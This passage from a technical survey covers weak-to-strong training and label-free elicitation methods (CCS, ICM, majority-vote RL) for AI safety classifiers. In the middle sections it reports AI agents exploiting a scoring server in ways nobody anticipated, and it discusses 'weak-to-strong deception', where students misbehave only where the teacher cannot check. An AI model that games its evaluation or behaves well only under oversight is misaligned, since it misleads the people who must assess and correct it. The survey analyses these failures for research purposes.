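| Test | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising unsafe prompts, one teacher | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 |
| Recognising unsafe prompts, several teachers voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 |
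| Average toxicity of continuations (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.627 |

The student improved on its teacher by 2.5 points, while gold labels would have added 13.8. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore 0.025/0.138, or 0.181. A classifier that labeled every prompt unsafe would be right on 56% of this collection.

For the second row, Ye and colleagues trained several teachers on different random samples of the data and combined their predictions by voting. Voting raised the student's score but lowered its PGR, because the teachers improved by more than the student did. A developer who picked the method with the higher PGR would therefore have chosen the worse classifier. PGR measures how much a student gains over its teacher and does not directly measure how many harmful prompts get through.

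The paper prints a PGR of 0.373 for toxicity, but its formula gives (0.222 − 0.259)/(0.200 − 0.259), or 0.627. The printed figure is one minus this, so it appears to be the share of the gap that remained. The corrected result looks much better than the one for unsafe prompts, but it shares a weakness with Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Scores from the same toxicity tool were used both to select the training texts and to evaluate the models.

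Ye and colleagues also give an example of an unsafe prompt that neither the teacher nor the student recognised. A student can score higher on average without correcting the teacher's mistakes on the most dangerous prompts.

### Why a student can surpass its teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can do better through two effects. In pseudo-label correction, the student gets some texts right that the teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it does well on texts the teacher left unlabelled, like the neural network that recognised the side effect of magnesium when all of Snorkel's rules abstained.

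Their example of a teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse holds, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly by giving those two words all the weight, and it then learns nothing more. The rule is harder to copy for a student that starts from a good representation of meaning, because it makes similar predictions for reviews with similar meanings, whichever words they use.

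Suppose a slur list wrongly labels a tweet hateful because the tweet quotes a slur while condemning it. The list correctly labels many similar tweets harmless because they condemn the abuse without repeating the slur. If the student model treats paraphrases alike, it can copy the mistake only by mislabelling those other tweets too, which raises its training loss. Correction therefore depends on mislabelled texts having enough correctly labelled neighbours, a condition Lang and colleagues call expansion.

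They turn this into a bound on the student's error. For texts of one true class, let *e* be the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half, and *d* the share of texts on which student and teacher disagree. Let *c* measure expansion: any large enough share *s* of the correctly labelled texts must have neighbours among at least a share *c* × *s* of the mislabelled ones. If the student gives each text the same label as all its neighbours, and *d* is not too large, then

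student's error ≤ *d* + *e*(1 − 1.5*c*)

With *e* = 10%, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 8%, the student's error is at most 8% − 2% = 6%, so it has corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. With *d* = 0, the bound would be −2%. An error can't be negative, so a student that treats neighbours alike cannot agree with this teacher on everything.

Lang and colleagues also extend the result to students that treat most, but not all, neighbours alike. Some earlier work on self-training had given guarantees for correcting label errors, but the theory of labelling functions had not. In a simple version of the film example, under a bound by Fu and colleagues, the student's error on the labelled texts can be up to 4*e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the teacher's error. If the teacher's error is 10%, the bound is 36%.

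The film reviews gave mixed support. Each figure for the student is the worst of five training runs.

| | Measured *c* | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error where the teacher abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected the teacher's errors on negative reviews but not on positive ones, where expansion was weaker and the teacher was less accurate. It did much better than guessing on unlabelled reviews, both positive and negative. If harmless texts behaved like the negative reviews and harmful texts like the positive ones, a safety classifier could correct its teacher's false alarms, repeat all its misses, and still have a good PGR.

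Harmful text may also fit the theory less well than film reviews do, because changing a few letters can turn a harmless tweet into a hateful one.

### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues directly tested the role of copying. They added a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's answer and asked for the student's, which made imitation effortless. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. In another test, they replaced the teacher's labels with gold labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the teacher's error rate. The student could not predict these errors and was far more accurate than its labels.

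Weak labels for harm often contain predictable mistakes. When Burns and colleagues put all the label errors on the longest questions, the student models quickly learned the pattern. Hauptvogel and colleagues' labelling functions, which favoured longer chatbot responses, would produce a similar pattern of errors.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this with human teachers, because a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included. The students in the experiments may also have seen similar questions during pretraining, which would make the right answers easier to draw out than knowledge that no person has written down.

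The student copies its teacher more closely as training continues. In reward modelling with a wide gap between teacher and student, accuracy on gold labels often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR in this setting and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that moment requires gold labels.

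Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that this conflict is inherent in the method. They prove that the student's loss on the true labels can be lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times √*D*, where *D* is the average KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training on the teacher's labels reduces *D*, which also lowers the limit on how much the student can improve on the teacher.

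They derive a similar limit for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. With two classes, the student's calibration error lies within √(1 − e^(−*D*)) of the teacher's. Even at *D* = 0.01, when the student imitates the teacher closely, this limit allows a difference of about 10 percentage points.

Yao and colleagues tested these results with small models on CAI-Harmless, a set of response pairs from *Constitutional AI* in which one response is marked as less harmful. Better teachers produced more accurate students. Larger students tended to be less well calibrated, and as teachers got larger, the student's calibration first improved and then worsened. An operator who blocks text above a fixed probability would therefore need to recheck the threshold after changing either model.

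Yao and colleagues describe the preferred responses in this dataset as human choices. But in *Constitutional AI*, a language model compared the responses for harmlessness, so the "ground truth" in these tests may itself be machine judgements.

### Deciding when to use the teacher's label

If some of the teacher's labels make the student worse, leaving them out might help. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the student to estimate whether it can already answer a question correctly. To get training examples, they have it answer questions from another dataset with known answers and record which ones it gets right.

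When the estimated probability that the student knows the answer exceeds 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on a mix of nine-tenths the teacher's label and one-tenth the labels of similar questions. Unlike the confidence loss, this method adjusts its reliance on the student's answer for each question.

In the tests, the student was Qwen-14B and the teacher was either GPT-2 or the much better Qwen-1.8B. The three datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense reading (CosmosQA).

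| Teacher and dataset | PGR, plain training | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

Selective labels did best in every row of the results table, but the students remained well below the accuracy reached with full supervision. With GPT-2 as teacher, accuracy on BoolQ rose from 64.9% to 68.6%, compared with 89.9% under full supervision. The confidence loss had worked well for Burns and colleagues, but on BoolQ it left the student less accurate than its teacher.

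The method still needs gold labels, but they can come from a different task. For safety training, a developer could train the estimate of knowing on an existing hate speech dataset, then apply it to a harm that has no labels. In the tests, the estimate carried over between kinds of question, for example from science to reading comprehension. None of the tests concerned harm, where the right answer often depends on the operator's policy, so a model can identify what a prompt asks for and still misjudge whether a particular service forbids it.

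### What refinement cannot remove

A strong model can also improve the labels before training. In label refinement, it reads some of the teacher's labelled examples in its prompt, answers each question again, and trains on the new answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under certain assumptions, both this method and plain training on weak labels leave an error that more data does not remove.

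They assume that a pretrained model contains several concepts, or ways of answering, and that safety training only changes how often it uses each one. The teacher's examples help the model infer which concept the developer wants, but they contain mistakes and rarely identify it with certainty, so the refined labels are a mixture of answers from different concepts.

Suppose a model has learned both a strict and a loose definition of harm, and the developer wants the strict one. If the examples lead the model to the strict definition 90% of the time, it will label a text that only the strict definition forbids as "harmless" 10% of the time. Producing more labels in the same way repeats this mixture of definitions. Plain training instead fails because it combines the pretrained model's biases with the teacher's.

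Somerstep and colleagues prove that the predicted probabilities never reach the true ones, but a classifier can still make the right decision, because a 90% probability falls on the right side of a cut-off of one half. If the examples pointed to the strict definition only 40% of the time, the decision would be wrong too. The proof is consistent with the theory of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, because a student can surpass its teacher without ever reaching the ceiling. Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that would avoid the error by working backwards from the mixture to the original concepts, but they call it idealised and possibly impractical.

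### A nearly closed gap in 2026

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents searched for better ways to train a student on weak labels. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 454* that the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results.

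The data came from a chat dataset, so the score does not show that the gap would close for harmful text. The agents could also submit attempts repeatedly to a scoring server, which could help them find methods that suit one particular test. Anthropic found that they exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production. Hauptvogel and colleagues' study had a smaller version of this problem, because the best of nine mixtures owed some of its lead to selection on the evaluation set.

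### Obedience only where the teacher can check

A student with a high PGR might still behave badly on what only it understands, while behaving well on everything its teacher understands. For example, a teacher that recognises some illegal drugs but not methamphetamine would not detect a student's harmful answers about methamphetamine. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls this weak-to-strong deception and tests for it on CAI-Harmless.

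Yang and colleagues trained each student twice, once on the teacher's harmlessness labels alone and once with a competing goal added. In the explicit version of this conflict, the loss also rewarded the student for preferring the more harmful response. In the implicit version, the student learned from 4,000 pairs about helpfulness at the same time. The researchers then collected the test pairs that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these pairs that the strong model "knew" and the teacher did not. A model "knew" a pair if, after training on gold labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

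The scores for reward models were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. Scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. The pattern also appeared when the student was trained only on which response the teacher preferred, without the probabilities, and in tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

The word "deception" suggests more than the experiment can establish. Yang and colleagues built the conflicting goal into the training, so the student did not develop it on its own. They also found a similar pattern without a conflicting goal, but acknowledge that the teacher's wrong labels could have caused it.

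In the explicit version, simple arithmetic may explain much of the result. When the student prefers the more harmful of two responses, the reward for harmful choices applies with a weight of 0.5. The combined loss is then lowest when the student gives the less harmful response a probability of *w*/1.5, where *w* is the probability the teacher gives it. If *w* is 0.9, the student's probability is 0.6, so it switches to preferring the less harmful response and the reward for harm no longer applies. If *w* is 0.6, the student's probability is 0.4, and it still prefers the more harmful response.

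The dividing line is *w* = 0.75, which is also the confidence below which Yang and colleagues count a pair as unknown to the teacher. A student would therefore tend to give way where the teacher's confidence is low, even if it had no information about what the teacher knows. This calculation does not cover the implicit conflict, and it treats each pair separately, although one network has to fit them all. Yang and colleagues also report the same pattern at other confidence thresholds.

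Chance also explains part of the score's rise with student size. A stronger student knows more that its teacher doesn't, so more of its errors would fall in that area even at random. Yang and colleagues checked this for one teacher and found that the score grew faster than that area, especially in the explicit version.

These errors would be hard for the teacher to find, whatever their cause. When Yang and colleagues trained the student only on the teacher's correct and confident labels, the deception scores did not improve. This filter removes harmlessness training on the cases that the teacher finds difficult, so nothing counteracts the competing goal there. Using a medium-sized model as an intermediate teacher lowered the scores and made the final student more accurate, but did not eliminate the effect.

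## Labels derived from a model's own coherence, 2022 to 2026

Unlike weak-to-strong training, which takes its labels from a weaker model, coherence-based methods need no outside labeller. They search for a set of judgements about many texts that are consistent with one another according to the model itself, and use these as the labels. A related approach compares many answers to a single question and rewards the model for giving its own most common answer. Coherence-based methods rely on the assumption that pretraining has already given the model concepts such as truth and harmlessness, so training only has to elicit them.

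### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) a year before Burns's weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI. CCS answers yes-or-no questions from a model's internal activity and ignores what the model writes:

1. Each question becomes a contrast pair, two statements that differ only in the answer. For a guard model, these could be "Is this message harmful? Yes" and "Is this message harmful? No".
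2. The language model reads both statements, and the software records its internal activity at the last token.
3. The software subtracts the average activity for all "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for "No". This removes the difference between the two words, which would otherwise hide the difference between true and false.
4. A linear probe turns what remains into a probability that the statement is true.

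A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to one. If the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability *y* and the "No" statement a probability *n*, the loss for the pair is

loss = (*y* + *n* − 1)² + min(*y*, *n*)²

With *y* = 0.9 and *n* = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the second term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by answering 0.5 to everything. The formula uses no labels and gives the same loss when *y* and *n* are swapped, so training does not determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the more accurate one.

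CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five language models and ten datasets on subjects such as film reviews and news topics. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% and a probe trained on gold labels gave 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between them. CCS was also less affected by misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues filled one model's prompt with wrong answers, the accuracy of its written answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

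### Many features satisfy the same loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of a text meets the consistency test that CCS uses to find truth. The case for CCS depends on few other features doing so. For example, a probe might respond to whether a message mentions football. If the message does, the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. If it doesn't, the values are reversed. Each pair adds up to one and the smaller value is always zero, so the loss is zero, although the probe has nothing to do with harm.

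The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distracting features to real data. They appended the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained CCS probes on a 70-billion-parameter model from 50 random starting points. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion.

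In another test, the prompt described Alice as someone who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion on the text in question, yet almost half of the probes predicted the answer she would give.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which the data vary most and does not use the consistency rule. CCS therefore seems to find whatever feature is most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same difficulty, because representing what different political groups and cultures believe helps a language model predict internet text, and each group's beliefs can be consistent. This is a particular problem for labeling harmful text, since groups disagree about what is offensive.

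### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) added a stricter requirement, that labels predict one another across the whole dataset. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), scores a complete set of labels in two ways.

Mutual predictability, *P*, measures how well a pretrained model can infer each label from all the others. The software puts the other texts and their labels into the prompt and reads off the probability of the remaining label. *P* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The second quantity, *I*, counts logical contradictions. For example, "response A is better than B" and "response B is better than A" cannot both be true. The overall score is

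*U* = *α* × *P* − *I*

where *α* is usually 50, or 20 to 30 if the search is too slow. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few texts, typically eight.
2. It draws another text, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that the model considers most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every consistent combination for the two texts and keeps the one with the highest *U*.
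4. It accepts the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount *d*, it accepts with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and declines.
5. It repeats from step 2, and finally the model trains on the labels.

Occasionally accepting a worse score keeps the search from getting stuck early. The search accepts a drop of 5 with a probability of 61% at the start and about 2% after 1,000 steps. It can also undo early mistakes by returning to texts it has already labelled. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

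Their example for harmlessness has four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. There are 16 ways to label the statements true or false. Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4, which leaves four. Wen and colleagues give no probabilities, so the ones below are invented to show how the score works, with *α* = 50.

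| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | *I* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | 0 | −183 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The labels in the third row favour both honesty and cheating on tests, so they fit no single concept. The labels in the second row fit a reversed idea of harmlessness. The first row ranks above the second only because of the meaning the model already attaches to "harmless".

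The labeling in the last row is useless but has the highest score. Identical labels are very easy to predict, and the four contradictions (the formula counts each pair in both directions) lower the score only slightly when *α* is 50. The search therefore repairs contradictions directly in step 3. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, ICM almost always ended up with identical labels on comparisons of chatbot responses.

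### Results with and without human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Alpaca, a dataset in which each user query has two responses and the task is to say which is more helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned a pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,048 examples for each kind of label except CCS, which trains only a probe.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy on Alpaca |
|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% |
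| Human annotators | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 65.2% |
| CCS | 53.0% |

Each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four. ICM therefore beat ordinary crowdwork, a lower standard than careful annotation. Its lead is also small, given that each accuracy was measured on 933 examples and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The low score for CCS may even overstate its performance, because Wen and colleagues picked the best layer of the model and the better of the two readings. On school mathematics and common misconceptions, ICM came within about one point of training on gold labels.

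Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Anthropic lists long inputs as a limitation of ICM, because many labelled examples have to fit into one prompt. For this experiment, the researchers instead divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and had it relabel the part left out. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses this way, trained a reward model on them, and used it for reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production.

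The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the responses, so the safety result shows only that one reward model gave higher scores to that assistant's responses.

Tests of the reward models themselves were less favourable to ICM. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 ICM labels beat 512 human labels by 6%, but 5,000 human labels beat 5,000 ICM labels on average, so an organisation that can afford thousands of good human labels would get a more accurate reward model from them. However, a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness in training. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found this for models that grade each step of reasoning. Its label-free version was competitive with versions trained on expert annotations,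 which suggests that ICM's weakness in mathematics may not apply to every label-free method.

### Two revealing controls

Wen and colleagues tested whether models do well on these tasks simply because they tolerate bad labels. They flipped some gold labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given ICM's labels did substantially better than models given the altered gold labels.

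Random errors matter little only when there are enough examples for them to average out, and these tests put a limited number of examples in the model's prompt. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they match the model's own concept of the task. Random errors conflict with that concept, while ICM's errors are mostly ones the model would tend to make anyway. In safety training, the method therefore preserves any errors in the model's concept of harm.

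The other control used a preference that the model had no way to guess. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the labels that fit together best reflected some ordinary idea of a good poem.

### What produces the gains

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which components of ICM mattered. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking the model directly and giving it many gold-labelled examples. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a percentage point of gold-labelled examples, so the dataset is a weak test of label quality. The example probably helps by showing the model what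 kind of task it faces.

A simple procedure recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. It uses the model's answers from one round as examples for the next and removes contradictions after each round. This is close to self-training, except that it prompts the model instead of training a new student.

Gold labels regained their advantage with more data. Growing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy with gold labels by roughly ten points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that large training runs teach the model something new, which training on its own labels cannot do.

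They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, below chance, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without gold labels, a user could not tell when to stop the search. The results on common misconceptions have another weakness, because the consistency rule for that dataset used the true labels to decide which answers had to agree. If the model recognised one answer as false, the rule could reveal that others were false too.

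### Which moral concepts the model already has

How well ICM works for safety depends on which values are prominent enough in the pretrained model for the search to find. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested this with four open models. On 2,024 everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, matching or exceeding the accuracy of models trained on human labels.

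Results varied with the kind of moral reasoning. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, where the model judges which of two experiences is more pleasant. In a test of whether models affirm human rights equally for 213 identities, errors fell from 12.0% for the pretrained models to 4.1% with ICM. The smallest improvements were for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. These are common grounds for hate speech, so ICM may help least with some of the groups that a safety classifier most needs to protect.

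The gold labels in these tests are popular opinions, so agreement with them shows that the models have learned common moral views. This is useful for a safety policy that follows those views.

### Harder tests in 2026

Most of these datasets favoured coherence-based methods. They had about as many true items as false ones, every item had an answer, and no other feature stood out more than the correct label. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. ICM required too much compute, so they replaced it with a less demanding procedure that feeds a model's answers back to it as examples. They also used CCS and other probes.

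They first added distracting features to school mathematics problems. When the prompt included a professor's preference for one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by over ten points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The size of the drop seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model.

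Two datasets naturally contained a second feature that could distract a method from the intended one. One held political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The other, Civil Comments, consists of comments on news sites. When the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness. A developer who wanted labels for one kind of harm could therefore end up with labels for another.

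The next problem was class imbalance, which is unavoidable with rare harms. It could matter because CCS subtracts the average during normalisation. Suppose a true statement adds 1 to some part of the model's activity and a false one subtracts 1. If 99% of texts are harmless, the statement "this text is harmful: Yes" is nearly always false, and its average is −0.98. Subtracting that average leaves −0.02 for harmless texts and 1.98 for harmful ones. The signal almost disappears from 99 pairs in 100, so the probe can lower its loss more by following another feature that divides the texts evenly.

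Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of imbalanced training data using sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one; guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, adds that detection was poor even with balanced data, partly because of features such as length.

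Imbalanced training data did not always hurt CCS. On mathematics, CCS did much worse when every training solution was correct, as expected from the arithmetic above, but it did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong.

Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle and spread out the mathematics scores. They measured the share of the total score variation that came from within the mathematics items. Equal confidence on both kinds of item gives 50%, and no unsupervised method reached 60%. Feeding answers back as examples led the model to mark all politically liberal answers as correct. A guard model trained on such labels could treat disputed policy questions as settled, whereas Qwen3Guard's "controversial" class would have flagged them.

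### Partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, hoping that at least some would track the right feature. They also tried adding gold labels from an easier task. Combined probes based on principal components did not track political leaning, the distracting feature, but they failed on Civil Comments. No combination was reliable across all the tests.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed an earlier remedy, which sorts contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately to remove distracting features that its pairs share. Canavan and colleagues found that it did not appreciably improve results when the prompt mentioned the professor's opinion. They did not test any method that retrains the whole model, and they concede that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic. They mainly warn that such failures can go unnoticed,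 because people use these methods when they have no gold labels to check the results against.

### Coherence as regularisation

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that coherence can produce accurate labels because it is a form of regularisation. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its data.

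They define coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers when each answer is added to the prompt for the next. ICM is a close variant that predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set formed by choosing the most likely answer to each question. In their example, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, but people who put mayonnaise on one nearly always put it on the other. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.175 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, so it is the more coherent pair.

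A probable set of answers also has a short description. Encoding a label that the model considers 99% likely takes about 0.01 bits, and one that it considers 10% likely takes 3.3. Suppose that a set of labels takes *L* bits in total, and that a developer has gold labels for *N* randomly chosen texts. With probability 1 − *δ*, the difference between the set's accuracy on those *N* texts and its accuracy on all texts is at most

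√[(2*L* + log₂e + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*]

With 10,000 gold labels and *δ* = 5%, the limit is 14 percentage points if the labels take 200 bits and 32 points if they take 1,000. Lowering the 32-point limit to 14 would require about 49,000 gold labels. These are worst-case limits, and far fewer gold labels may be enough in practice.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the best lower limit on accuracy comes from measuring description length with a model that closely matches the process that produced the true labels. A pretrained model is usually the closest match available. They did not compare coherence with other forms of regularisation, and they acknowledge that their proof does not show that coherence works better.

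The theory also allows that coherence can be taken too far. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers repeatedly replaced answers to mathematics problems with ones that fitted the other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to an average peak of 45.9%, typically around the twentieth round, but fell to 35.6% by the fortieth, so they recommend stopping early.

The most coherent set of labels could still be false. Qiu and colleagues argue that knowledge from pretraining rules out most false but coherent sets. The tests by Canavan and colleagues give reason for caution, because political leaning was coherent and prominent enough to displace factual accuracy.

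### A safety policy that pretraining text does not reflect

An online forum for people recovering from eating disorders might forbid any mention of calories or body weight. Most people who write on the internet treat such remarks as harmless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 messages break ordinary rules against abuse and another 50 break only the rule about calories and weight. Labels that follow the ordinary concept of harm would be 95% accurate but would miss 50 of the 80 violations. They would also be highly consistent with one another, so neither mutual predictability nor a check for contradictions would reveal the problem.

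The forum's operators can state the rule in the prompt, but Wen and colleagues did not do this with the poems about the sun. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles, as in *Constitutional AI*, and that ICM then label which response follows each principle better. People would still have to check whether the model interprets the principles as intended, because most methods tested on Civil Comments followed a more prominent concept even though the prompt named the right one.

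Qiu and colleagues suggest measuring coherence with a model already trained on the desired values. But for an unusual policy, that training would require the labelled examples that the operators lack. In a small test, Qiu and colleagues also found that increasing the size of a pretrained model improved the match between coherence and answer quality more than increasing the size of a chat model did.

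Some gold labels therefore seem unavoidable, and they are most useful on messages that the policy forbids but ordinary standards allow. A random sample of 100 messages from this forum would contain about five such messages. A keyword search for numbers and units of weight would find more, but they would be less varied.

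## Models that learn from their own majority vote, 2025 and 2026

ICM looks for labels that fit together across many texts. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) instead looks for agreement among many answers to a single prompt. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced it for mathematics. The model trains on the very questions it will be tested on, without seeing the correct answers:

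1. The model writes 64 responses to a question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Software extracts the final answer from each response, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Half of the responses go into training. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model votes in the next round.

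A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, after training on its own majority votes. On MATH-500, a larger and easier set, training on votes worked almost as well as training on the true answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which develops nearly the same method, predicts that this approach will work as long as the majority answer in each round is better than a typical single answer.

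TTRL can tolerate many wrong labels in mathematics. On AIME 2024, the first votes gave the right label for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the true answer is 7 and ten responses give 3, 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The pseudo-label is 3, so the two responses that give 3 are wrongly rewarded, but the other eight are also wrong and correctly get no reward.

This protection disappears when there are only two possible answers, such as refusing and complying, because a wrong label then rewards every wrong response and no correct one.

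### How the first majority takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why a wrong majority feeds on itself. If a share *p* of the responses agree with the majority, one round of training can raise that share to at most

new share = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how far training lets the model move from its previous version. In other words, a round can multiply the odds of the majority answer by up to *k*. Suppose *k* is 2, each round has its full effect, and the model should refuse a certain harmful request.

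| Share of refusals at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

The arithmetic is the same in both rows because the reward depends only on agreement. In the second row, where refusal is the right answer, a sample of 64 responses initially has a majority of refusals about 4% of the time. After one round, the chance falls to about one in 200,000. This is the same confirmation bias found in self-trained classifiers, except that here each round also produces the votes for the next.

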